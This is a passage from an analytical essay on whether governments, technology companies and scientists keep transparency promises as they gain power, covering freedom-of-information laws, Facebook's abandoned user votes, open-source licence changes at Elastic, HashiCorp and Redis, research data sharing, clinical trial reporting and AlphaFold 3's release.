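Berliner (2014), in *The political origins of transparency*, tested the insurance argument with event-history models, which estimate how the likelihood that a country without a transparency law will pass one at a given time changes with its politics. Countries were more likely to pass a law when opposition parties posed a more credible threat and when control of the executive had changed hands often in the recent past.

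South Korea fits the timing Berliner describes. The candidates in its 1992 presidential election promised an information law. The winner, Kim Young-Sam, had a parliamentary majority but did not pass one for years. Kim's party lost that majority in April 1996, parliament passed the law in December, and a year later the opposition won the presidency. Berliner interprets this as a ruling party insuring itself against defeat. But the timing would be the same if the law passed only because the party no longer had the votes to block it.

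Gregory Michener's work gives some support to that alternative. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, leaders who control parliament delay or resist strong information laws, while leaders without that control accept them as a concession, for their symbolic value or because others impose them. Blair weakened his own bill, and his majority of 179 put him in a good position to do so.

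Michener also finds that leaders support strong laws more as the number of parties in their cabinet rises. A strong law lets the head of a broad coalition check what allied parties are doing in the ministries they run, while a prime minister who governs alone gives up secrecy and gets little in return. Michener draws mainly on Latin America, with a detailed study of Brazil, where broad coalitions are common, so the finding may matter less in countries where one party usually governs.

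Mexico offers an unusually direct comparison of a party in and out of power. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed for 71 years without an information law before losing the presidency in 2000. The country passed one in June 2002. Berliner notes that the new governing party, the National Action Party, at first promoted a weak draft, while the PRI supported a stronger one. The PRI's change after losing power is what the thesis predicts.

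Daniel Berliner and Aaron Erlich looked for the same pattern among Mexican states, which passed their own laws at different times. According to Fisman and colleagues' summary of the 2015 paper, the extent of political competition predicted passage there too. Comparing states within one country is useful because, unlike countries, they share a national government and much of their history.

### Refusals before an election

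A government that passes an information law must still decide how well to obey it with each request. Fisman and colleagues studied these decisions using MuckRock, a service that sends requests to American agencies and tracks the replies. They relied on users often sending the same request to many agencies at once, some in places with an upcoming election and some not.

In August 2020, one requester sent identical records requests to a number of police departments, five of which gave a clear answer. Portland, Oregon, was 70 days from a mayoral election, and the other four cities had none in the next 180 days. Portland rejected the request after the election. But New York and Pittsburgh also rejected it, and Salt Lake City complied late. Only Orlando sent the records on time.

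The main analysis covers 4,269 such requests in 269 matched groups, with 2,674 sent to city agencies and 1,595 to state agencies. A request counted as failed if the agency rejected it or took longer than a deadline based on the election dates in its group. About 37% failed. An upcoming election for mayor or governor made no detectable difference on average. The estimated failure rate was 1.2 percentage points lower with an election approaching, with a margin of error from about 7 points lower to 4 points higher.

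The change before elections differed between states. In the quarter of states with the highest rates of federal corruption convictions among state and local officials, the failure rate rose by 11.1 points, or 30% of the usual rate. In the remaining states it fell slightly, but the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance. The increase came mostly from rejections rather than delays, and the overall pattern held when the researchers left out any one state, any one type of agency or the heaviest users of the site.

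Corruption may not be the cause, because corrupt states differ from others in many ways. However, adjusting for income, population and the strictness of the state's information law changed the result little. More than half of the requests went to police departments, so the result may not apply equally to schools or tax offices.

Politicians could influence these decisions, since mayors and governors appoint many agency heads. In Atlanta in 2017, a television station asked for the water bills of properties that the mayor and his brother owned. Fisman and colleagues report that the mayor's press secretary told staff to be "as unhelpful as possible".

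The study tests electoral pressure, not length of tenure, so it treats a mayor facing voters after one term the same as one facing them after four. Everyone in the comparison is already an incumbent, so it can't show whether winning office made any of them more secretive. But it helps explain why incumbents refuse. If all incumbents feared exposure equally, refusals should rise everywhere before a vote, when exposure would hurt most, but they rise only where officials probably have more to hide.

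These findings can be reconciled with Berliner's. A governing party that expects to lose office benefits from an information law because the law will mostly bind its opponents. But the same party has more to fear from the release of a damaging document in the last weeks of a campaign, because it could lose the election as a result. Close competition can therefore encourage a government to pass an information law and still tempt its officials to evade it before an election.

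### Years in office and the number of requests

Worthy argues that politicians become less likely to support transparency the longer they are in power. He cites Blair, Obama and David Cameron as examples. Cameron promised the "most transparent government ever" in 2010, and in 2015 he set up a commission to review the Freedom of Information Act. The commission reported the next year that the Act was working well and needed no new restrictions.

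British figures offer tentative support for Worthy. The share of information requests that central government granted in full fell from 55% in 2013 to 50% in 2014 and 39% in 2022, all under Conservative prime ministers. But a general trend towards secrecy could also explain the fall. If tenure is the cause, openness should recover when a new party takes over and then decline again.

Australia had no such recovery after Albanese won office in May 2022. The Guardian reports that in 2022–23, agencies for the first time refused more freedom of information requests than they granted in full.

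In Britain, disclosure improved in some respects after Labour returned to power in July 2024. Public bodies granted 37% of answerable requests in full between April and June 2025, up from 26% in the same months of 2024, the Conservatives' last full quarter, according to *Freedom of Information statistics*. The share had barely moved by the first quarter of 2025. Full refusals also rose, from 26% to 35%, so the ratio of full grants to full refusals stayed at about one to one. Speed improved much more clearly, with officials answering 92% of requests on time, up from 74%. Faster answers benefit the public, but they don't show that the new government was more willing to release its records.

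Other governments have opened up more decisively. India's parliament passed an information law in 2002, but it never took effect. The Congress Party and its allies returned to power in 2004 and introduced a new bill, which became law in 2005. In Florida, Scott's predecessor Charlie Crist created the Office of Open Government by executive order in 2007. British governments have gradually extended the Act to more bodies. They also now publish the kind of guest list for Chequers, the prime minister's country house, that one MP spent 18 months trying to obtain from Blair's government.

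A government can disclose more records while granting a smaller share of requests, because the number of requests tends to grow. British departments received about 20,000 requests a year between 2005 and 2008, and later usually received between 30,000 and 38,000, according to the Institute for Government. *Asking for more* reports that they received 46,545 in 2025. Gavin Freeguard, then at the Institute, told PoliticsHome that some departments were handling more requests with fewer staff (*Ministers accused of 'keeping public in the dark'*).

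Australian freedom of information requests rose by 25% in 2024–25, to 43,456. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Freedom of Information Act 1982 by Selected Entities* (2026) judged three departments, including the prime minister's, "partly effective" in handling requests in 2024. In 2017, under a Coalition government, an audit found three bodies "generally effective".

In 79% of the requests the auditors examined in 2026, the departments had not documented their searches as their own rules required. In 30%, they had kept no record of the advice given to the decision-maker. They also kept poor records of how consultation with ministers' offices had affected decisions. Overwork could have caused all these gaps, but so could a wish to hide political interference.

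When applicants appealed to the Information Commissioner, 54% of the reviews led to the release of more information, so some of the secrecy went beyond what the law allowed. This doesn't mean that half of all refusals were wrong, because people probably appeal against the least defensible ones.

Workload is a less plausible explanation for what Fisman and colleagues found. Agencies in the most corrupt states turned down more MuckRock requests before elections, even though the number of requests did not rise.

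## Do companies close up once users depend on them?

Companies are a more direct test of the effect of lock-in than governments, because their users can leave at any time and some products are much harder to leave than others. If lock-in lets a company become secretive without losing many users, the company should keep its promises while people can easily go elsewhere and weaken them once leaving becomes hard. Facebook roughly did this. But several software companies broke equally firm promises while complaining that far larger competitors were making money from their work, so users' dependence can't be the whole explanation.

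### Facebook's user votes

In 2007 Facebook had nearly 50 million accounts, and its rival MySpace had about twice as many users. That year Facebook launched Beacon, which tracked its members on other companies' websites, and partly retreated within weeks when members protested. In February 2009 Facebook promised that users would vote on future changes to its privacy policy and other governing documents (Srinivasan, 2019, *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*). Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the company "can't just put in a new terms of service without everyone's permission".

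Facebook promised users notice of new rules and a say in them, but a vote would bind the company only if 30% of active users took part.

Turnout never came close to 30%. In the first vote, in April 2009, it was 0.32%, and about 75% of voters preferred Facebook's new terms to the old ones. Facebook said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It also said it would consider lowering the threshold for later votes, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported.

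In June 2012, a user vote still bound Facebook only if 30% of users took part, and 342,632 of some 900 million did. Facebook had warned that it would treat a result below the threshold as advice, and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reports that it did not follow the users' verdict. The last vote, that December, was on new terms that removed the voting clause, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that 87% of the 668,125 voters opposed ending the votes. Facebook ended them anyway because turnout was only 0.067% of a billion users, a figure given in Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012).

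Facebook waived its turnout threshold when most voters agreed with the company and enforced it when most disagreed. The promise also weakened as Facebook grew, even though its wording stayed the same, because the number of voters needed to bind the company rose from about 60 million in 2009 to about 300 million in December 2012.

Facebook justified ending the votes by criticising the rule that any proposal with 7,000 comments went to a ballot. The rule "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", the company said in a statement quoted by DW's *Facebook in the firing line*. The complaint has some merit. By 2012, fewer than one user in 100,000 could force a vote, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* credits the June ballot to a campaign led by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student. But Facebook could have raised the number of comments needed and lowered the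 required turnout. It could also have publicised the December vote better. Many users complained that they got no notice of it by email or when they logged in, and others that the email didn't explain how to vote.

Srinivasan, who used to work in digital advertising, argues that promises like this one were a way of competing and were dropped once the competition was gone. Facebook backed down over Beacon while it still trailed MySpace. In 2010, when MySpace was advertising stronger privacy controls, Facebook assured people that it didn't use data from its "Like" buttons on other websites for advertising. In June 2014, after MySpace, Friendster and dozens of other networks had left the market, Facebook announced that it would. Srinivasan also cites a 2018 customer survey in which Facebook scored 67, below almost every American airline, even though its user base was still growing. One would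 expect this of a company whose users dislike it but can't easily leave.

Her account fits the timing of the tracking better than the end of the votes. She says only that the rivals had left "by early 2014", more than a year after the last ballot. For 2012 she relies on Facebook's billion users and the difficulty of leaving a network where one's friends are. That is plausible, but Facebook had also just sold shares to the public, and the new shareholders wanted revenue. These events came so close together that we can't tell from her history which mattered most.

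Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019), a reply to Srinivasan, accepts that a young firm may use promises to compete. It would apply antitrust law only to promises that a company both makes and breaks while it is a monopolist. That rule would not cover a company that makes a promise as a challenger and breaks it after becoming an incumbent, which is the case that matters most here.

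### Researchers' access to posts

Twitter and Meta, Facebook's parent company, later restricted access to their data, which outsiders had used far more than the votes. Twitter had let academics collect posts in bulk for free, but in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it replaced free access with paid plans. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but fewer people can use it because researchers must apply for access and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

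Meta's decision fits the theory much better than Twitter's. Twitter had not gained any power over its users, and it had an obvious motive to charge for its data because it was losing advertisers and carried heavy debts from Musk's purchase. Meta was rich and secure. Reporters had used CrowdTangle for years to publish unflattering lists of the most popular posts on Facebook, so the tool exposed Meta to criticism, and few people would leave Facebook because researchers had lost it. Both decisions are weaker evidence about promises than the Facebook votes, because the companies withdrew a service rather than a commitment as explicit as Zuckerberg's.

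### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Software licences are better evidence because they state exactly what outsiders may do with a company's code. An open-source licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code, and sell a service based on it.

In February 2018, the founder of Elastic, which develops the search engine Elasticsearch, wrote in *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), "We will remain an open source company." Two months later, Elastic said that it had not changed the licence of its existing open-source code, "and we never will". That quotation comes from *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, in which AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a competitor, announced its response to Elastic's change of mind. But WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* also reported that Elastic had broken its promise. In August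 2018, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, made an equally firm promise about its code, which was under BSD, a licence with very few conditions: "It is BSD and will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018).

Elastic changed its licence in February 2021 and wrote in a footnote to the old promise that "circumstances have changed". HashiCorp, which develops Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, changed the licence on its own products in August 2023, and Redis followed in March 2024. Under the new terms, outsiders could still read the code and most could still use it for free, but they could no longer freely sell it as a competing service. Versions already released kept their old licences, so anyone could copy the last open version and develop it separately, which programmers call forking.

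Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that companies have moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. She accuses some of these companies of "open washing", or trading on the reputation of open source after abandoning it. Elastic titled the announcement of its licence change "Doubling down on open, Part II". Redis more candidly acknowledged that its software no longer met the standard definition of open source.

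### Market power or competition from the cloud?

All three companies gave much the same reason. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google were selling hosted versions of their software, and the companies said these providers contributed too little in return. A Redis executive called the change "the only way to compete with Amazon and Google" in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete"*. By this account, the companies were small firms without a dominant position, defending themselves against much larger ones.

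The new licences support that account, since they restricted competitors and left ordinary users alone. A company that wanted to exploit captive users would more likely have started charging them. Elastic's complaint also fits Foster's figures. In the year before the change, Elastic's staff wrote about 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch, and only three outsiders made ten or more commits (recorded changes to the code). Amazon replied that it had made over 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the free library Elasticsearch depends on. That is a fair point, but Elastic was still paying for most of the work on Elasticsearch itself.

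The complaint is much weaker for Redis. In the year before its license change, 12 outsiders who each made at least five commits accounted for 54% of all commits, while the six Redis employees who did the same accounted for 28%. The outsiders worked for companies including Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent. Redis employees added more lines of code, but Foster attributes much of that to a few very large changes.

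In the same 2018 post that promised to keep the BSD licence for ever, Redis complained that cloud providers were selling services based on other people's open-source code "for hundreds of millions of dollars". Redis already knew about this threat when it made the promise, so the threat alone can't explain why it broke the promise more than five years later.

These companies had come to need goodwill less. Foster quotes Dirk Riehle, who studies open-source businesses, as arguing that vendors abandon open source only when "they feel they need the goodwill of open source less urgently than before". By then the product has found its market, and investors want a return. The download figures fit this. Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* reports that when the company changed its licence, over 90% of new downloads were already of a version under its own restrictive terms. Redis (2024) reported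 that the equivalent share for its recent versions was more than half. Before they imposed a closed licence on everybody, both companies could see that most new users would accept one.

A company can thus be a challenger to Amazon and an incumbent to its own users. Competition from cloud providers gave companies more to lose by staying open, while an established user base reduced the benefit. As in the worked example of the disclosure threshold, the two together should reduce openness much more than either would alone. Redis's history is consistent with this, because it already faced the competition in 2018 but kept its promise until it had less need of it.

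Pressure from investors probably mattered as well. MongoDB, a database company, restricted its licence in 2018, a year after listing on the stock market. HashiCorp restricted its licence 20 months after listing, and Elastic 27 months after. But Redis had not listed when it restricted its licence, and Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, restricted parts of its platform while still private.

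There is little evidence that closing their code made the companies more money. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined the four listed companies and found that revenue grew at about the same rate after the licence change as before, where earlier figures existed. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable, which would be surprising if they had great power over their customers. RedMonk, an analyst firm that had three of them as clients, stresses that the sample is tiny and that nobody knows how the companies would have done under the old licences. Their revenue might have slowed, as they feared.

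Amazon complicates the idea that companies close up as they gain power. It is far larger than Elastic, yet it kept its own copy of Elasticsearch, called OpenSearch, under the original open-source licence. In September 2024 it handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation. By then Amazon's regular contributors were writing 63% of new lines, down from 80% in the first year, as more outsiders joined. Amazon earns its money by renting out computers to run such software, so it loses little revenue by keeping the code open. It was also the newcomer in search-engine development, with users to win from Elastic. Its behaviour makes sense if openness depends on a company's position in the particular market rather than its overall size.

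### What the forks changed

Of the three projects, only Redis lost all its regular outside contributors after its license change, according to Foster's figures. It went from 12 to none within six months. Elasticsearch had three before its change and two in the year after, while Terraform had two both before and after.

Eight days after Redis changed its licence, a group of people who had left the project started Valkey, a fork under the Linux Foundation with the old BSD licence. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies, 18 of whom already knew the code from working on Redis. By the time Redis reopened its code, Valkey had over 700 contributors in total and the backing of Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to a press report reproduced in OpenUK's *Redis reverts to open source* (2025).

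After HashiCorp moved Terraform to a restrictive licence, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking it to reconsider. But only 31 people did most of the first year's work on OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, and none of them had contributed to Terraform. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote over half of the new lines of code. HashiCorp was still using the restrictive licence a year after the change.

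Elastic and Redis both went back to open source by adding an open-source licence called the AGPL to their existing options. Elastic did so in August 2024, three and a half years after closing, and Redis in May 2025, after 13 months. The AGPL is stricter than the licences they had abandoned, because anyone who offers a modified version over a network must publish the modifications. Redis had rejected it for its add-on modules in 2018, saying that it didn't stop cloud providers from selling the code and that some large enterprises forbade their developers to use AGPL code. Although Redis is open source again, it has still not kept its promise that the code would "always remain BSD".

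Riehle (2025), in *Re-relicensing to open source explained*, interprets Redis's return to open source as a commercial strategy that combines a paid licence, a free one that forbids competition, and a strict open-source one. On that view, Redis became open again in a way that its business could sustain.

The reversals fit the prediction that companies open up again when their position weakens, but the companies explain them differently. When Elastic announced its return, its founder wrote that the closure had been "painful" but had "worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, suggested in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust* that Elastic may have been responding to OpenSearch's success. Either account would give Elastic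 a reason to reopen, since openness would carry less risk if Amazon had stopped reselling its code, and Elastic would need its users' goodwill more if OpenSearch was attracting them. Figures for how many customers moved to OpenSearch before August 2024 could help decide between these accounts.

Redis comes closer to admitting a loss. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, its chief executive, Trollope (2025), also says the closure achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintain their own fork, but he concedes that it "hurt our relationship with the Redis community". Redis, which had lost all its regular outside contributors, reopened much faster than the other company, which had few to lose. With only two cases, that could be chance. It could also be partly due to Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and blogs as antirez. He rejoined the company in November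 2024 and hoped that he had "contributed a little bit" to the decision to reopen.

Reopening doesn't reliably bring developers back. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, compared projects' activity in the year after they adopted their first licence with the year after they adopted their last. Among projects that moved from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, activity fell in C projects and rose in Python projects. The projects chose when to switch, so other changes may have caused some of these differences.

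Because Redis could be forked, unhappy users could move to nearly identical software written by many of the same people. Facebook users who left could not take a billion other users with them, so those who voted in December 2012 had no comparable way to penalize the company for ignoring them.

### Reports that companies went on publishing

Some large companies have kept up a disclosure as they grew much larger. Google began publishing figures on governments' requests for its users' data in 2010. Microsoft, Facebook and Apple followed in 2013, and all four have continued for over a decade. These reports should be among the easiest disclosures to drop, since few users would leave Google if it stopped publishing them, so their survival suggests that market power doesn't always weaken openness.

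Publishing the reports does companies little harm, however, and takes little extra work. A rival can't build a better search engine from the number of police requests that Google received, and the company's lawyers have to log each request anyway. When the figures are embarrassing, the embarrassment also tends to fall on governments. In 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had alarmed customers abroad, the companies had a strong interest in showing how few accounts the authorities had asked about. Once several of them published such figures, a competitor that stayed silent would have seemed to be hiding something. The theory predicts that even a company with captive users will keep disclosing under these conditions. The reports are therefore a counterexample to the idea that dominant companies become more secretive about everything, but they are consistent with the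 idea that these companies withhold information that would harm them if shared.

Transparency reports also have limits. American law lets companies report national-security demands only in broad ranges, and a count of requests doesn't show whether a company should have resisted more of them.

Twitter had published similar reports since 2012, but they lapsed after Musk's takeover. The company, by then called X, did not issue another full report until September 2024. In the meantime it had a new owner and far fewer staff, but it had gained no market power.

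## Do scientists and research sponsors keep promises to share?

Many scientific papers end with an offer to share the underlying data with anyone who asks. Most of the scientists who make this offer have no political power or market lead to protect, so their record shows how often transparency promises fail for ordinary reasons.

### What happened when someone asked

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, by Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, examined articles that BioMed Central, an open-access publisher, published in January 2019. The publisher requires every article to state whether outsiders can get the data. In 2021 the team, based in Croatia, emailed to ask for the data from 1,792 articles whose authors had offered to share it on request. Only 254 replied, and 122 (6.8% of the 1,792) sent the data.

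Most of the others never answered. *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021), a thesis on the same study, counts 1,461 authors who did not reply and 77 dead email addresses. Among those who replied but sent nothing, 23 asked for more details and then stopped replying, 14 cited patients' consent or an ethics committee, and 12 no longer had access to the data. One asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" Ten requested a confidentiality agreement and stopped replying after the team had signed it.

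The 7% figure probably understates how often a researcher who needed the data would get it. Authors usually promise data on "reasonable request", but the team requested data it did not plan to use. One author declined to prepare files for "a study that is not interested in the data itself". Gabelica also gave up on ten authors who sent him to a web portal.

*A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (Müller, Ficco and colleagues, 2026) covers 377 requests for unreported brain-imaging results that the team actually needed for its meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many papers. The team had not picked authors who had promised to share, yet 29% of the requests brought something useful. It also asked for less than Gabelica did, usually summary results instead of raw data. The odds of a reply were about eight times as high when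 someone on the team knew the author, and less than half as high when the team used the address printed in the paper. Junior researchers often serve as the contact for a paper and then change jobs, so many of the requests sent to printed addresses may have reached nobody.

A newer study of authors who had offered their data found much the same as Gabelica. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 clinical research authors. Of these, 137 replied and 43, about 10% of those emailed, said they were able and willing to share. According to the abstract, 31% "ultimately provided access", but that is 31% of those who replied, and the team asked only whether they would share, without requiring them to send any data.

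Promising to share data seems to have had almost no effect on whether authors did so. In an earlier study of 619 anaesthesiology trials, Gabelica obtained data from one of the 24 trials whose papers had a data-sharing statement and 23 of the 595 whose papers had none, or about 4% of each group.

Journals can easily get more authors to promise data, but getting the data itself is harder. Archer and colleagues found a data-sharing statement in 90% of articles in cardiology journals that required one, compared with 6% in journals with no policy. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before an international editors' policy on such statements with 65 from after it. None of the earlier trials had a statement, while 11 of the later ones did. Five of those 11 offered data on request, but the researchers couldn't reach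 anyone at any of the five. They obtained data for two trials from each period.

David Moher of the University of Toronto concludes that journals should stop accepting promises to share data on request and should check access before they publish, according to Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026). This would avoid time inconsistency, because authors would have to upload their data while they still wanted the journal to publish their paper. Only 11% of the BioMed Central articles pointed to data already in a public repository, while 42% offered them on request.

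### Drug trials and a law without fines

Research sponsors often fail to share results on time even when the law requires it. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a clarifying rule took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of them, and on time for 40.9%.

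DeVito and colleagues found that companies and large sponsors were more likely to report clinical trial results on time, the opposite of what we would expect if power made organisations secretive. After they adjusted for differences such as a trial's phase and location, a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Tripling the odds would raise a 30% chance of reporting on time to about 56%. Experience mattered even more. Sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time of those in the bottom quarter, and 17 times the odds of reporting at all. The US government had the lowest rate, posting 31.4% of its own trials on time. An earlier study by the same team found that companies and large sponsors also did better under European rules.

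The most likely reason is that posting results is mostly paperwork, which is easier for a sponsor with hundreds of trials than for a professor with one. Companies also need approval for their next product from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law. And rivals can copy little from a table of results, particularly if a patent protects the drug.

This is good evidence against the idea that powerful organisations disclose less. It is weaker evidence about what happens to one organisation as it grows, because DeVito and colleagues compared different sponsors at a single date. They also measured size by number of trials, so a large university counts as a big sponsor even though it has no market power.

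But they also found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company, rather than a university, had sponsored them. Companies may file routine results promptly and deliberately hold back a few, or the overdue trials may come disproportionately from companies that have run out of money. Knowing whether the results were favourable would help to separate these explanations, but the study did not record this. Commercial success doesn't guarantee prompt reporting either. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took longer, on average, than the one-year limit to appear.

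Academics who don't post trial results in a registry often publish them in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, in a sample of 1,091 trials at seven Californian universities, 46% had summary results in the registry and 69% had a journal article. Registry entries, unlike articles, usually don't count towards promotion. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, also attributes universities' failure to report results more to weak career incentives than to deliberate concealment.

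The law has barely been enforced. It allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, and DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no fines. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight formal notices and still no fines. Two of the notices had gone to individual doctors, one to a foundation and five to companies, none of them among the industry's largest. The FDA sent two more in October, to the drug developers Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

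TranspariMED blames much of this on a badly drafted law, which forces FDA staff to search each trial's files to determine whether the law covers it. But the agency has also chosen to be lenient. In 2018 it told DeVito's team that it wanted voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action". Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the agency later rejected a petition for fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 of these warnings between 2013 and April 2026.

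On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It announced that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results in the registry. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, complained that "companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some companies surely are, but the announcement gave no separate figures for them, and DeVito's study suggests that universities are more often at fault.

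TranspariMED cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at only 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, although the definitions differ. Reporting therefore seems to have improved even though the law's penalty (P in the condition for keeping a promise) has in practice been close to zero. DeVito's team may deserve some credit because it runs a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor.

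Even an unenforced law may be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the trials that thirty leading British universities had listed on the registry and whose results were due had no results there. The researchers thought the American law covered only four of these trials. Some of the universities will have reported their results in journals or other registries, so comparing this 90% with the 36% for trials covered by the law exaggerates the law's effect.

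### Does success make scientists more secretive?

Surveys of American life scientists give some support to the idea that successful people share less. In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published the answers of about 2,200 university researchers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. About 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for reasons such as applying for a patent or protecting a scientific lead. About 9% had refused to share results with other academics. Researchers commercialising their work had roughly three times the odds of delaying publication and more than twice the odds of refusing to share. Refusals were also more common in work resembling the Human Genome Project, where competition was intense, and slightly more common among researchers who published more.

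Eric Campbell, Blumenthal and others surveyed geneticists in 2000 and published the results in the same journal in 2002. Of those who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, although colleagues refused only about 10% of requests. Only 12% of geneticists admitted to refusing anyone. Of those who had withheld something, 80% said that producing it took too much effort, 64% that they were protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% that they were protecting their own.

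The effort of sharing was the most common reason for withholding data, followed closely by rivalry. The effect of seniority is harder to interpret, because the head of a laboratory may withhold data for the sake of its most junior members. Like a busy government department, a scientist with a famous result may refuse more requests simply because more arrive.

Like the trial figures, these surveys compared different people at one time, not the same people before and after they succeeded. Scientists also describe their own conduct generously. *Codifying Collegiality* reports a survey in which 83% to 92% of life scientists claimed always to meet journals' requirements to share methods, data or biological materials. That may be largely true, because a journal can hold up a paper until the author complies. It's harder to believe a survey, cited in Gabelica's thesis, in which 77% of trial researchers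 who had received requests for data said they had granted them.

### The genome race and AlphaFold 3

Lost files and dead email addresses cannot explain the failure to share data in the two best-known contests between open and private science. Craig Venter launched Celera in 1998 to sequence the human genome faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project, whose laboratories put new sequence online every day under the Bermuda rules. Celera said it would release its data every three months, but it dropped that plan and sold subscriptions to its database instead.

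Both sides published in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. *Science* normally required authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but it let Celera keep its data on its own website. Academics could download up to a million bases a week for free if they agreed not to pass them on. At that rate, downloading the whole genome would have taken over 50 years. To download more, they needed their institution's signature.

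Celera's commercial stake can explain why it weakened its promise, because nobody would pay for a database that the company was also giving away. Power can't be the reason, since Celera had not yet won anything. Rivalry gave Celera a reason to guard its sequence and the public project a reason to release its own, since every free release made Celera's product harder to sell.

In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and gave its sequence to the public database. By then the public project had finished its own free genome. This is weak evidence for the prediction that companies open up after losing a lead, because Celera had little left to protect once its data was four years old and had a free substitute.

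AlphaFold is a better comparison because the same developer made different choices at different times. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in 2020 by a wide margin. Despite this clear technical lead, DeepMind published the code in July 2021 and soon added a free database of predicted structures. An academic team had just released a competing program, RoseTTAFold, which may have prompted DeepMind to publish sooner.

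That November, DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, announced Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that would use such systems to design drugs. The two companies together developed AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible medicines. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code, although the journal normally expects authors to provide code central to a paper. Readers got a written outline of the algorithm and a website that allowed a small number of non-commercial predictions a day. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest.

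Days later, DeepMind promised to release the system for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. DeepMind kept this narrow promise, which it had made under pressure, while it was still a leader in the field.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial work. *Nature*'s editors also mentioned biosecurity. Vetting applicants for the weights could help with biosecurity, but banning commercial use would hardly deter an attacker, and the ban does protect Isomorphic. DeepMind was already ahead when it published its code in 2021. Between the two releases, its commercial stake in drug design grew much more clearly than its lead did.

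For most scientists, lack of effort best explains a broken promise to share, since they get almost no reward for answering a stranger's email. Commercial stakes better explain deliberate secrecy about valuable work, and rivalry can increase that secrecy. Status is the explanation with the weakest support, because large and experienced trial sponsors reported more than small ones and the surveys show only a slight link between a researcher's output and refusals to share. A successful company's broken promise to share may be unrelated to its success, because over 90% of the scientists whom Gabelica and his colleagues asked for data also failed to provide them.

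## Have AI developers disclosed less as they have grown?

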